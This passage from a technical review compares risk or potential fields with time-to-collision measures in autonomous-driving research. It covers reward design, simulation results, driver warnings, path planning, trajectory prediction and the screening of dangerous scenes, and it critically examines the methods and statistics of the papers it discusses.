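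Comfort is another reason. If passengers dislike having a car 1.5 m away, their discomfort matters even when nothing happens, and a perceived-risk field such as the closeness part of the C-SPF can represent it. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) deliberately changes the objective by adding a risk term based on an ellipse around the car that accounts for both geometry and motion.

A field that estimates crash probability is harder to justify as a permanent penalty if the reward already contains a realistic crash penalty. The reward would then penalize the same crash twice, or many times if the field predicts it at every step of the approach. Knox and colleagues list such overlap among their warning signs. If the simulator's crashes are realistic and the field only serves to speed up learning, a shaping term is the better choice.

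A designer can also use a penalty temporarily. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method by Behboudian and others that reduces the extra reward to zero during training. The final stage uses only the original reward, so the best policy is the same as it would be without the penalty. The agent still needs enough training at that stage to unlearn any habits it learned from the penalty.

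### Choosing the weights

Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that explained their process had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the agent drove well. This can fit the reward to one algorithm and one simulator, with unknown effects in others. Knox and colleagues recommend setting the true reward first, on its own merits, and then tuning only the shaping reward.

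They suggest two checks that need no training. The first is to compare the reward for a parked car with the reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Suppose a reward function gives 1 point for each kilometre of a 10 km trip and subtracts 4 for a crash. Crashing halfway then scores 5 − 4 = +1, while staying parked scores 0. Of the nine published reward functions they could test, seven gave the crash a higher score than staying parked.

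The second check is to calculate the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. With a crash penalty of 10 in the same example, a car that crashes once every 10 km gains 10 and loses 10, so it breaks even. Any car that crashes less often scores higher than a parked one. An average field penalty of 0.2 per kilometre would raise the break-even distance only to 12.5 km. Raising it to 500,000 km would take a crash penalty of about 500,000. None of the nine rewards had a longer break-even distance than Knox and colleagues' estimate of the distance between crashes for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, although one of the nine was for a racing game.

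A realistic crash penalty can teach an untrained agent never to move, because nearly all of its first attempts at driving end in a crash. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

The field's weight, w, needs a similar comparison. The designer can list manoeuvres that should increase the total reward and ones that should reduce it, then work out what each implies for w. The overtaking manoeuvre above incurs a penalty of 1.0 × w and gains 0.5, so it increases the total only if w is below 0.5. If the agent can gain 1.5 by tailgating for 100 steps at a field value of 0.3, the penalty is 30 × w, and w has to be above 0.05 for tailgating to reduce the total. Any weight between 0.05 and 0.5 meets both conditions, and adding more manoeuvres will narrow the range. If no weight meets all the conditions, the field penalises some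 acceptable manoeuvres too heavily compared with dangerous ones, and the designer has to change the field itself.

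## What reinforcement-learning experiments have found

The fairest test of a risk field as a reward is to train two agents that differ only in their risk term and compare how they drive in the same traffic. Most studies instead compare the field with a reward that has no risk term, or introduce it together with a new learning algorithm or a safety filter. Comparisons with TTC are especially rare, partly because few researchers have used TTC as a reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* cites only two papers for TTC penalties.

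### Comparisons with time-to-collision

The clearest comparison is in *Predictive Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Safety Potential* (2025). Researchers at Yonsei University trained agents to control the throttle and brake at a roundabout in the CARLA simulator, using four rewards with different safety terms.

| Safety term in the reward | Success | Collision | Neither |
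|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 21.75% | 0.25% |
| Distance to other vehicles | 81% | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| TTC | 88.25% | 10.25% | 1.5% |
| Safety Potential | 94% | 3% | 3% |

The last column covers the remaining drives, most of which probably ran out of time. Adding a simple emergency guard after training cut the Safety Potential agent's collision rate to below 1%.

All the rates are multiples of 0.25%, which is what 400 test drives per agent would give. If there were 400, the TTC agent had 41 collisions and the Safety Potential agent had 12. That difference is too large to be due to chance in the test drives, but it could be due to chance in training, because the same algorithm can produce a noticeably better or worse driver when it starts from different random values.

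Safety Potential measures how much the vehicles' forecast paths overlap a short time ahead, with a weight that depends on time. A car that stays alongside would normally add nothing to it, however close, so it is not a repulsive field. The result is therefore evidence for forecasting paths, not for placing a repulsive field around each surrounding vehicle.

Roundabouts are also difficult for TTC because it assumes that each vehicle keeps its present course. After 2 s, a car circling at 8 m/s on a radius of 20 m will be about 6 m from where a straight-line forecast puts it. A forecast that follows the curve avoids this error, but would have less advantage on a straight motorway.

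*Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces TTC with a repulsive field. The field uses virtual mass, so trucks repel more strongly than cars, and the risk is the total strength of the forces from up to six surrounding vehicles. The agent drives on a 2.8 km, three-lane motorway in the traffic simulator SUMO, where about a quarter of the vehicles are heavy. The reward at each step is twice the agent's speed minus the risk, with a further 100 subtracted for a collision or for speeding.

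The experiment consisted of six trials, with different random seeds, at each of three traffic densities. None of the agents had a collision, so the comparison is based on conflicts, counted using thresholds of 3 s for TTC, 3 m/s² for DRAC and 2 s for PET. PPO, SAC and DDPG in the table are standard learning algorithms. HPPO is a version of PPO that first decides whether to change lanes and then chooses an acceleration.

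| Driver | Conflicts, sparse traffic | Conflicts, medium | Conflicts, dense | Speed, dense (m/s) | Field score, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPPO with TTC | 3.33 | 2.17 | 4.34 | 19.9 | 2.19 |
| HPPO with the field | 0 | 1.17 | 0.66 | 22.4 | 0.92 |
| SAC with the field | 2.17 | 4.17 | 2.17 | 15.5 | 1.52 |
| PPO with the field | 3.83 | 4.33 | 5.83 | 18.7 | 3.04 |
| DDPG with the field | 1.75 | 3 | 7.5 | 15.3 | 0.73 |
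| Rule-based driver model | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 21.2 | 0.62 |

The first two rows differ only in the risk term. HPPO had fewer conflicts at every density with the field than with TTC, and it drove faster. The conflict counts are small, though. If each trial was a single drive, the dense-traffic averages correspond to 4 conflicts with the field and 26 with TTC.

The agent trained to avoid a short TTC did surprisingly badly on a count based partly on TTC. It also had more conflicts than the rule-based model, which involves no learning. The most likely explanation is that the TTC term had the wrong form or weight. Chen and colleagues don't report either, so the experiment shows only that their field beat one particular TTC reward, which may have been a poor one.

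The choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of risk term. In dense traffic, the four algorithms trained with the same field had between 0.66 and 7.5 conflicts, a larger difference than the one between the field and TTC. Adding an attention mechanism, which lets the network give more weight to the most relevant past moments, lowered HPPO's conflicts further to 0.33 and raised its speed to 26.1 m/s.

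Chen and colleagues then had the agent replace single cars in the highD motorway recordings, and repeated this thirty times. HPPO with the field averaged 3.84 conflicts, compared with 4 for the human drivers it replaced, at almost the same speed. They did not test the TTC agent on these recordings.

### Adding a risk term at junctions

*Balancing Progress and Safety* compares a reward that includes a risk term with the same reward without it. The agents have to cross junctions without traffic lights in CARLA, using a camera and a laser scanner. They trained on seven junctions and were tested on three others. Both rewards cover traffic rules, progress, driving style and comfort, and include penalties for crashing or leaving the road. Both agents had the same network, settings and number of training steps.

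| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with risk term | Off-road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The 21% decrease in collisions reported in the abstract is in percentage points, and the relative decrease is about 42%. The drop in collisions overstates the benefit, because many drives that would have ended in a collision ended off the road instead. At the highest density, collisions fell by 23.9 percentage points while off-road exits rose by 12.8. The risk term may have pushed the car sideways, away from other vehicles. The success rate, which reflects both kinds of failure, rose by 12 points on average.

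This experiment does not show that a field works better than TTC, because the risk term contains both. Half of its weight goes to an ellipse with fixed safe distances. The other half uses braking distances from RSS for vehicles on the same road, but TTC for vehicles on crossing paths:

penalty = −log₁₀(TTC / 7 s)

The formula gives 0 when TTC is 7 s or more, 0.24 at 4 s and 1 at 0.7 s or less. The TTC calculation assumes the worst case, with both vehicles accelerating towards each other as hard as they can. Since all the tests were at junctions, the TTC part may account for much of the improvement. Training a third agent with only the ellipse would have shown how much.

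The agent also drove very slowly, at average speeds of about 3 m/s (11 km/h). The reward sets a desired speed of 4 m/s. The paper does not give the number of training runs, so the differences could partly reflect one lucky or unlucky run.

### Several changes at once

Jin and colleagues use a field in a two-level controller. One network chooses a lane and a target point about once a second, and another sets the steering and acceleration every 0.1 s. At each level, the reward subtracts five times the field's value, and a safety mechanism replaces actions that are too risky according to the field. They trained each agent with five random seeds in Highway-Env, a simple motorway simulator, and tested it over 100 drives.

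| Controller | Collision rate, simulator | Collision rate, highD | Speed, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, no safety mechanism | 0.07% | 0.05% | 12.7 m/s |
| Two levels, with safety mechanism | 0.03% | 0.02% | 12.6 m/s |
| Plain PPO | 0.01% | 0.02% | 8.9 m/s |

The safety mechanism more than halved the collision rate with almost no loss of speed. But this comparison mainly tests the field as a filter on actions, and it is unclear whether the version without the mechanism kept the field in its reward. Jin and colleagues leave plain PPO out of their safety comparison because it drove too cautiously, but even after allowing for its lower speed, it had roughly half as many collisions per kilometre as their best controller. The speed reward, as printed, grows as the car gets further from its target speed, so it would need correcting before the experiment is repeated.

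Hu and colleagues limit a risk score that comes from a learned prediction rather than from a field over the road. They trained every agent with five seeds. On the hardest SUMO route, which combines junctions, a roundabout and a motorway, their method completed 95% of test drives and crashed in 5%, according to their table, although their text puts the collision rate below 1%. The best competing method completed 88% and crashed in 12%. At a simple junction with light traffic, the basic SAC algorithm did just as well as their method, completing 99% of drives compared with 98%.

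Removing only the model of how other drivers reason about each other raised the collision rate from 6% to about 11%, and removing only the adjustable safety boundary raised it to about 9.5%. No experiment removed the limit on risk, so its contribution is unknown. The closest substitute is a comparison with SAC-Lag, which limits actual crashes and violations instead of predicted risk. SAC-Lag completed 81% of drives and crashed in 17%, but it also lacked the predictive model and the check on risky actions during testing.

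Hu and colleagues also compared their agent with ten licensed drivers in a driving simulator. In a motorway scenario where the lead car could stop suddenly or another car could cut in, the agent succeeded more often than the drivers. It had practised that scenario for 1,000 episodes, but the drivers had only one standardised training session.

In *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving*, the agent's input includes an image of the field and an image of the traffic. The method also uses a modified reward, a network that gives more weight to high-risk parts of these images, and a filter that blocks dangerous actions. It had fewer collisions than the competing algorithms, but any of these changes could have contributed, so the result can't be attributed to the field.

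Liu subtracts a penalty based on the field from the agent's reward and includes TTC in the agent's input. Liu compares three versions: one with neither the field penalty nor risk-based selection of training scenarios, one with only the penalty, and one with both. Comparing the first two would isolate the effect of the penalty, but Liu presents the results only as curves and charts, with no numbers in the text, and names no simulator. Liu lists collision rate as a measure but does not include it in the training curves or the comparison of versions.

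Two other papers from 2026 combine a field with crash penalties in different ways. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* rewards the agent for speed and comfort, and adds the field's value to penalties for collisions and leaving the road in a separate cost. A single limit applies to the total cost, so an agent could stay within it by spending less time close to other cars while accepting a higher chance of collision.

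*Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a potential field on roads without lanes. The program simulates possible futures before each move and divides the penalty for a predicted crash by the number of steps until it happens. The field adds a penalty for getting too close, even when the simulated future contains no crash.

### Rewarding an adversary for raising the risk

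Researchers can also use a potential field to train a car to drive badly for testing. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Representation of Scenario Difficulty for Autonomous Driving*, trained an adversary in CARLA to cut in front of an automated car. The adversary earns up to 18 points per step for being close to that car, as measured by a potential field, and 200 points for causing a collision. Another reward term encourages it to drive slowly.

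The method then produces scenarios of graded difficulty:

1. Save copies of the adversary throughout training.
2. Pick the copies whose average return is closest to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the maximum.
3. Record how each one drives in random traffic.
4. Train a network to imitate all five, with the difficulty as an extra input between 0 and 1.

In an example at difficulty 0.2, the adversary changed speed smoothly and hardly affected the automated car behind it. At 0.5, it behaved more aggressively.

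The printed reward has an extra minus sign, which turns the closeness reward into a penalty. Without it, an adversary positioned like the third car in the motorway scene would earn almost the full 18 points a step. Steps last 0.1 s, so staying alongside for a little over a second would earn as much as a crash. An adversary might therefore learn to stay beside the automated car without cutting in. Yang and colleagues restrict the adversary's possible movements, which may prevent this, but an engineer who reuses the reward should check for this behaviour.

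The difficulty scale also depends on the field, since the scale measures how much reward the adversary collects. A high setting is hard for the automated car only if the field is high in situations that are hard to handle. One could check this by testing several different automated cars at each setting and counting how often they crash or brake hard.

### Scoring an agent with its own field

An agent trained to keep a field low will usually do well when the same field is the safety score, even if the field is unrelated to crashes. Chen and colleagues include their field's value among their safety measures, and it does not always agree with the others. In dense traffic, the DDPG agent had a lower field score (0.73) than the HPPO agent that used the field (0.92), but eleven times as many conflicts. The rule-based model scored lower than both, although it was not trained to reduce the field.

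The same problem affects comparisons of total reward. Jin and colleagues' safety mechanism raised the total reward by 5%, but the reward subtracts the field's value, and the mechanism blocks actions for which that value is high. Some of the gain would appear even if the field measured risk poorly. Liu's training curves compare episode rewards across methods, which is meaningful only if every method is scored with the same reward function.

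Conflict counts based on time-to-collision (TTC) are a more independent check on a potential field, but they favour an agent trained with TTC and miss dangers such as tailgating at equal speeds. Collision counts favour neither measure, provided the simulated collisions have realistic causes.

### Crash rates in simulation and on the road

All of these results come from simulators or recorded traffic. Simulated cars usually follow simple driving rules, so they rarely make the mistakes that cause real crashes, and recorded cars cannot react to the agent. Hu and colleagues leave tests with real vehicles and realistic sensor noise to future work. None of the groups repeated another's experiment, and each chose and tuned its own baselines. A more convincing comparison would involve tuning a field and a two-dimensional TTC with equal effort within the same reward, and training each agent several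 times.

The agents also crash so often that small differences between them are weak evidence about real driving. Even at a collision rate of 1% per roundabout, a commuter who drives through two roundabouts a day would crash about every 50 days. Chen and colleagues cite a rate of one crash per 0.81 million miles (1.3 million km) driven in the United States.

Jin and colleagues' rate of 0.03% looks much closer to that, but it can't be a share of drives, because even with 100 test drives for each of the five seeds, a single crash would be 0.2%. The car crashes about every 4 km if the rate is the share of 0.1-second steps that end in a crash, or about every 42 km if it is the share of one-second decisions.

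Zero collisions over a short distance is also weak evidence that an agent is safe. Six drives on Chen and colleagues' road cover only 17 km. An agent would have to drive about 3.9 million km without a crash, or 1.4 million times along that road, to show with 95% confidence that it crashes no more often than once per 1.3 million km.

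## Using a risk field as a live measure in warning, planning and prediction

A car can compute a risk field as it drives and act on the result at once, whereas an agent needs a reward only during training. Engineers use live fields to warn drivers, choose paths and predict what other vehicles will do. They also run fields over recorded drives to find dangerous scenes. The field is usually one part of a larger system, so it may contribute little to a good overall result.

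### Warning the driver

*REACT* computes its risk field on a grid around the car from the position, speed, mass and type of every nearby road user. The average over the whole grid sets the warning level, and the averages over eight directions show where the danger is coming from. A voice then tells the driver what to do, for example to brake because of danger ahead on the right. The driver brakes and steers, although the paper calls the system active collision avoidance.

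The paper claims 100% safe avoidance, with no false alarms and no missed dangers. That claim is based on only eight trials in four staged scenarios at 15 to 25 km/h. Drivers completed another eight trials without warnings. The table gives the time from when the other vehicle changed speed or course to when the driver reacted or the system gave a warning.

| Scenario | Driver without warnings | *REACT* warning |
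|---|---|---|
| Lead car brakes | 2.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Another car cuts in | 0.6 s | 1.7 s |
| Car approaches from behind | 0.8 s | 2.7 s |
| Paths cross at a junction | 4.8 s | 4.4 s |

The warning came 0.4 s before the driver's own reaction in two scenarios, and 1.1 s and 1.9 s after it in the other two. The paper attributes the difference for the car behind to drivers reacting too early, but does not explain the late warning in the cut-in. It also notes that drivers with the system tended to wait for its alert. If a driver waits 1.1 s longer to brake, the car travels another 6 m at 20 km/h and another 28 m at motorway speed. The system's processing time of up to 50 ms adds little more than 1 m even on a motorway.

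Eight trials without an error are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 31%. The false alarm rate is even less certain, because measuring it takes hours of ordinary driving and every trial here was a staged conflict. Some of the conflicts were also mild. In the scenario with a car behind, the rear car sped up to 20 km/h from 20 m back while the front car drove at 15 km/h, so contact was about 14 s away. A warning counted as correct in that scenario, but the same warning would be a nuisance in a slow queue.

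The paper also compares *REACT* with other measures in two scenes from the highD motorway recordings. In a cut-in, TTC, headway and RSS reacted only once the other car was in the lane, while *REACT* and the Driver's Risk Field reacted earlier. Two scenes are limited evidence, and the comparison used ordinary TTC, so two-dimensional TTC might also have reacted early.

A warning also has to identify the right road user. Pao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Fields as Scene Affordance for Behavior Change-Based Visual Risk Object Identification*, convert camera images into a map seen from above. They add repulsion around vehicles, pedestrians and road lines, and attraction towards the place where the ego car will probably be in 3 s. A neural network uses this field to predict whether the ego car will have to stop. The program then removes the repulsion of one road user at a time and flags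 the road user whose removal changes the prediction most.

On RiskBench, the benchmark that *MC-Risk* also used, this method reached an F1 score of 61.3%, compared with 41.0% for an earlier camera-based method. False alarms about vehicles in the opposite lane fell from 1,951 to 694. Most of the improvement in F1 came from the map and the target point, since the method reached 58.7% with both of them but no repulsive field. The field made more difference on real recordings from the nuScenes dataset, where the method scored 56.1% with the field and 46.2% with the map but no field. Pao and colleagues name the hand-set force constants as a limitation.

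In *A Conceptual Hybrid Simulation Approach for Advancing Safety in Connected Automated Vehicles*, Elezi, Anagnostou and colleagues (2025) plan a broader test, which they have not yet run. They want to compute a field for an ego car in CARLA, with SUMO supplying the traffic, and compare its alarms with those of TTC and PET in scenarios from EU regulations. Their evaluation criteria include true and false alarms and how much earlier the field reacts. The printed formula for this lead time has the wrong sign, so a field that reacts earlier would get a negative value. The lead time is also meaningful only if the two measures being compared raise the same number of false alarms, because a more sensitive threshold makes any measure react sooner.

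### Choosing between paths

A planner can follow the field's force directly, but the resulting path may be undrivable. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* adds that curvature limits and smooth-ride requirements are cumbersome to express as forces. Many planners therefore generate a set of drivable paths first and use the field to choose one.

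*RiskWorld* (2026) compares twelve candidate paths at each step, ten from patterns in recorded human driving and two slower alternatives. In *Predictive Risk Analysis and Safe Trajectory Planning for Intelligent and Connected Vehicles*, the planner cuts each candidate path into slices and checks each slice against the field predicted for the moment the car would reach it. Each slice has a desired speed, and the lowest applies to the whole path. The planner then picks the path that allows the highest speed. *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* uses the field earlier, to limit where the planner looks for path points.

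Other planners add up the field along each path. The motorway scene shows a weakness of this method. The table uses the Gaussian from earlier sections (σx = 20 m, σy = 2 m) and includes only the lead car.

| Path | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep driving at 25 m/s | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 3.26 |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2.92 |

The first path ends in a collision after 4 s, and the second never comes closer than 7.5 m. Their sums differ by only 10%, so a modest reward for progress could make the planner choose the path that collides. Using each path's highest value instead of the sum would not help much, since those values are 0.98 and 0.82. A planner that uses a field this broad needs a separate collision check.

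A sum is easier to interpret if its terms are probabilities. For each candidate path, *CorrRisk-WM* (2026) predicts how likely each surrounding vehicle is to intrude on the path or come within several near-miss distances. It adds these probabilities over the prediction period, uses the riskiest vehicle, and gives more weight to earlier events. It scales each path's score relative to the other candidates. If this scaling sets the best candidate to zero, that path will look safe even when every path leads to a crash, so the score can be used to choose a path but not to trigger emergency braking.

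### Smooth fields and jumps in time-to-collision

A planner can also start with one path and improve it, instead of choosing from a list. It calculates how the cost would change if each point on the path moved slightly, shifts the points in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats. Link and colleagues propose their field as a cost for model predictive control, in which a program keeps optimising the next few seconds of driving as the car moves.

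This only works if small changes to the path change the cost. *NH-TTC* (2019), a paper on collision avoidance for robots, points out that the method fails because TTC jumps between a glancing collision and a miss. This happens, for example, when the ego car keeps its speed and moves sideways to pass the lead car, on the side away from the third car.

| Sideways speed | Sideways offset after 4 s | Two-dimensional TTC | Lead car's field after 4 s |
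|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 4 s | 0.98 |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.8 m | 4 s | 0.90 |
| 0.4 m/s | 1.6 m | 4 s | 0.71 |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.0 m | Infinite | 0.59 |
| 1.0 m/s | 4.0 m | Infinite | 0.13 |

TTC stays at 4 s until the sideways speed reaches 0.45 m/s, so it doesn't show a planner moving sideways at 0.2 m/s that 0.3 m/s would be better. The field does, because it falls continuously as sideways speed increases. (At exactly 0 m/s the lead car's field has no sideways slope, but the third car's field does, and this starts the planner moving sideways.) However, the field hardly distinguishes a hit from a miss. It falls only from 0.71 to 0.59 between 0.4 and 0.5 m/s, although only the lower speed ends in a crash.

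TTC can also be made smooth. Like the collision score of the Composite Safety Potential Field, the cost in *RAP* (2022) depends on the time and distance of closest approach, assuming constant velocity. The cost is high only when both are small, so it falls gradually as a predicted collision becomes a near miss. The calculation divides by the relative speed, so a program needs a separate rule for when that speed is zero, as with the third car.

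This kind of smoothing depends on the simple motion model. *NH-TTC* notes that for vehicles with arbitrary dynamics, nobody knows in advance where the jumps are. But many road planners already assume constant velocity over a few seconds. For them, the need for smoothness is a reason to avoid raw TTC, but it doesn't rule out every cost function based on TTC.

Smooth fields can also make a car stop unnecessarily, as happened to the robot between two posts. Suppose two cars are parked on opposite sides of a narrow street, with 4.2 m between them. The ego car is 1.8 m wide, so it would have 1.2 m to spare on each side. With the same Gaussian around each parked car and a reward of 0.01 per metre of progress, a car that follows the slope stops 38 m before the gap, where driving another metre would raise the field by as much as the reward. TTC would not count either parked car as a risk, because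 the ego car is not on course to hit them. A planner can avoid this stop by comparing complete paths that continue beyond the parked cars, provided it looks far enough ahead.

### Predicting where other vehicles will go

A planner also needs to know where the surrounding vehicles will be in a few seconds. Drivers usually avoid places that feel dangerous, so a risk field should help to predict their paths. Wang and colleagues used a modified Driver's Risk Field for this. Ning and colleagues object that earlier fields measured only closeness, not the time left before a collision. Their predictor, STRAP, uses both scores of the Composite Safety Potential Field.

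STRAP receives the last 3 s of motion for one target vehicle and its neighbours, and predicts the target's next 5 s. The field enters in four places:

1. The program picks neighbours by risk instead of distance, keeping any vehicle with a closeness or collision score above 0.005.
2. It adds the scores to the motion data that it feeds into the network.
3. It predicts where the neighbours will end up, then calculates the target's risk at each of 100 possible end points. The network uses these risks when it predicts the path.
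4. During training, errors count for more in risky scenes. The loss is multiplied by e^(total risk) − β, or by 1 if that is larger, where β is a preset constant.

The fourth step adds up the risks from all the neighbours, so several low-risk neighbours can produce a higher factor than one high-risk neighbour. Six neighbours with a risk of 0.3 each give a factor of 6.0 before subtracting β, while a single neighbour with a risk of 0.9 gives 2.5.

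The table compares the average errors, in metres, of STRAP and STDAN, the best earlier predictor tested, on two sets of motorway recordings. The collision rows presumably group scenes by how soon the vehicles would have collided on their current course, since recorded vehicles rarely crash.

| Scenes | STDAN | STRAP, ordinary loss | STRAP, risk-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD, all | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
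| NGSIM, all | 1.87 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| NGSIM, collision within 1 s | 4.11 | 3.61 | 3.53 |
| NGSIM, collision within 2 s | 3.50 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| NGSIM, collision within 5 s | 2.22 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| NGSIM, no collision | 2.01 | 1.87 | 1.87 |

The error fell by 31% on highD and 5% on NGSIM. In the most urgent NGSIM scenes it fell by 0.58 m (14%), but the risk-weighted loss accounted for only 0.08 m of that. The remaining error of 3.5 m is almost the width of a lane.

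Removing the module that calculates risk at the end points raised STRAP's NGSIM error from 1.78 to 1.84 m. This 0.06 m increase is most of STRAP's lead over STDAN, but the test removed part of the network along with the field values. Replacing the field with TTC would have shown whether the field itself matters.

The highD result may also be too favourable. Ning and colleagues cut the recordings into 17.7 million segments of 8 s, about 160 per vehicle, so many of them overlap. They give the proportions used for training and testing, but do not say whether they kept all the segments from one vehicle in the same set. If they didn't, the network was tested on near copies of its training data.

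### Learning the shape of the field

Most of the fields so far have a shape that a designer chose by hand. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, let a neural network choose the shape for each scene. Their field covers an area 80 m long and 64 m wide, at eight moments over the next 4 s. The network places a Gaussian on every square metre for each moment, and predicts its weight w and its widths from sensor data. The field is the sum

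R(x, y, t) = Σ w·G(x, y)

where G is a Gaussian centred on one grid cell. No formula fixes how far the risk extends beside a truck.

There are no measurements of risk to train on, so the training uses five loss terms. Four set the field's value only at certain points, and the fifth keeps it low overall.

| Loss term | Where it applies | Value it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Cells off the drivable road | High, averaged over time |
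| Annotated vehicles | Cells that a vehicle will occupy, at that moment | High |
| Human path | Points on the human driver's path | 0 |
| Change of speed or course | Points the car would have reached at constant velocity | From 0 to 1, rising with the distance to where the driver actually went |
| Sparsity | Everywhere | Low |

The fourth term uses a driver's reaction as evidence of danger. If the ego driver in the motorway scene braked at 1 m/s², the car would be 8 m behind its constant-velocity position after 4 s. With a scale of 10 m, the target for the field at the constant-velocity position is 0.8, which is sensible because the lead car's bumper would be there. But a driver who slows down in the same way for a speed limit on an empty road produces the same target. The method gives this term less weight when the driver turns, but not when the driver brakes for a reason unrelated to danger.

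The benchmark is NAVSIM, in which the recorded traffic does not react to the planner. The scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road multiply the rest of the score, in which TTC has a weight of 5 out of 12. Adding the field raised one planner's score from 84.0 to 84.6 and a stronger planner's from 89.1 to 90.0. A version built on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, reached 90.7.

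A further experiment compared training targets with the same planner:

| Training target | NAVSIM score | TTC part of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Map of object types, no field | 89.06 | 95.42 |
| Field from a fixed formula | 89.49 | 95.80 |
| Learned field, sparsity weight 0.1 | 89.29 | 95.92 |
| Learned field, sparsity weight 0.5 | 90.02 | 96.36 |
| Learned field, sparsity weight 1.0 | 89.66 | 96.00 |

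The learned field scored 0.53 points higher than the fixed formula, which is direct evidence that a fixed shape limits performance. But learning the field only partly addresses the objection to hand-chosen fields, because designers still choose the weights of the five loss terms. With a sparsity weight of 0.1, the learned field scored lower than the fixed formula. The differences are small enough that repeated training runs would be needed to confirm them.

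These results are mostly about training. In the two conventional planners, the field shapes what the network learns, but the trained planner outputs a path without using it. Liu and colleagues tested live use separately. They took paths from trained planners and moved the riskiest ones down the field's slope while keeping them smooth and close to the originals. This raised one planner's score from 84.14 to 84.75 and another's from 88.08 to 88.43. They say that the field's values are not calibrated collision probabilities.

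### Finding dangerous scenes in driving logs

Test engineers have far more recorded driving than they can review, and almost all of it is uneventful, so they need a score that ranks the most dangerous scenes first. Liu ranks simulated scenarios this way for replay and repeated testing, using a score that includes TTC, distance, lane position, comfort and collisions.

Computing a detailed field for every vehicle in every frame is slow, so *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* computes it only for the training data. It calculates risk there by multiplying a modified Driver's Risk Field by a term based on kinetic energy. A neural network learns to predict this risk from the vehicles' past motion and a map, and then scores new recordings in about 38 ms per frame. The paper trains the network on INTERACTION, a set of recordings from merges, roundabouts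 and junctions in several countries, and tests it on busy city junctions from a different dataset, FLUID.

In the table, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous sample ranks above a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. PODAR is an earlier collision-risk model.

| Method | AUC | Average precision | Dangerous among the top 100 | Dangerous among the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
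| Field-trained network | 0.792 | 0.825 | 95% | 79.9% |
| PODAR | 0.726 | 0.785 | 89% | 76.8% |
| Headway | 0.676 | 0.777 | 98% | 73.2% |
| PET | 0.501 | 0.601 | 67% | 58.4% |
| DRAC | 0.493 | 0.615 | 72% | 59.3% |

The network ranks best overall, although headway does slightly better in the top 100. This comparison leaves out TTC, which the paper compares with the field in two other ways. Neither shows which measure selects dangerous scenes better. First, the median of 1/TTC is zero, while the field's median is 7.41. But the field's cost includes a constant that keeps it above zero, so harmless scenes would also score above zero. Second, in a single rear-end collision, the field rose steadily for 3 s, while 1/TTC rose sharply just before impact.

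The labels are a further problem. *FLUID* (2025) defines a conflict as a TTC of 2 s or less, combined with a check on the time gap between the vehicles. If the screening test used these labels, as seems likely, it measured how well each method reproduces a TTC threshold. The test would then favour TTC almost by definition, and would not credit the field for detecting any danger that TTC misses.

Dangerous samples also seem to have been common in the test. A ranking that is no better than chance has an average precision equal to the share of dangerous samples. PET ranked samples no better than chance, with an average precision of 0.60, so about 60% of the samples were probably dangerous. With that many dangerous samples, finding that 80% of the top 1,000 were dangerous is much less impressive than it would be in ordinary driving.

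An AUC of 0.792 would be far less impressive in a log where only 1% of the scenes are dangerous. If the scores of safe and dangerous scenes followed normal distributions with equal spread, flagging about the top 1% of scenes would find about 12% of the dangerous ones, and only about one flagged scene in nine would be dangerous. Reviewers would still save a lot of time compared with picking scenes at random, but they would miss most of the dangerous scenes.

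## Tests against crashes and near-crashes

A field that measures collision risk should be high before crashes and near-crashes and low the rest of the time. Researchers have checked this in simulations, on recordings of near-crashes and against crash counts at junctions. The design of many of these tests favours one measure, so the test conditions matter as much as the scores.

### What a fair test needs

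The outcome used to test risk measures must be defined independently of them. A recorded impact meets this condition, but a "conflict" defined as a TTC below 2 s does not if TTC is one of the measures being tested. Near-crashes are a reasonable compromise. In the American 100-Car study, which recorded 100 instrumented cars for a year, an event counted as a near-crash if the driver needed a rapid, severe manoeuvre to avoid hitting something. This definition doesn't depend on any formula, but it misses dangers that the driver never noticed and escaped by luck, because it relies on the driver's reaction.

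Thresholds have to follow the same rule for every measure, because any measure catches more crashes when its threshold is looser. One option is to set each threshold so that every measure catches the same share of crashes, and then compare false alarms. The rule should also account for warning time, because TTC falls to zero before every rear-end impact. Even a threshold of 0.1 s would catch every such crash, but too late to help.

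Events with sideways movement need two-dimensional TTC as a baseline, since ordinary TTC misses sideswipes.

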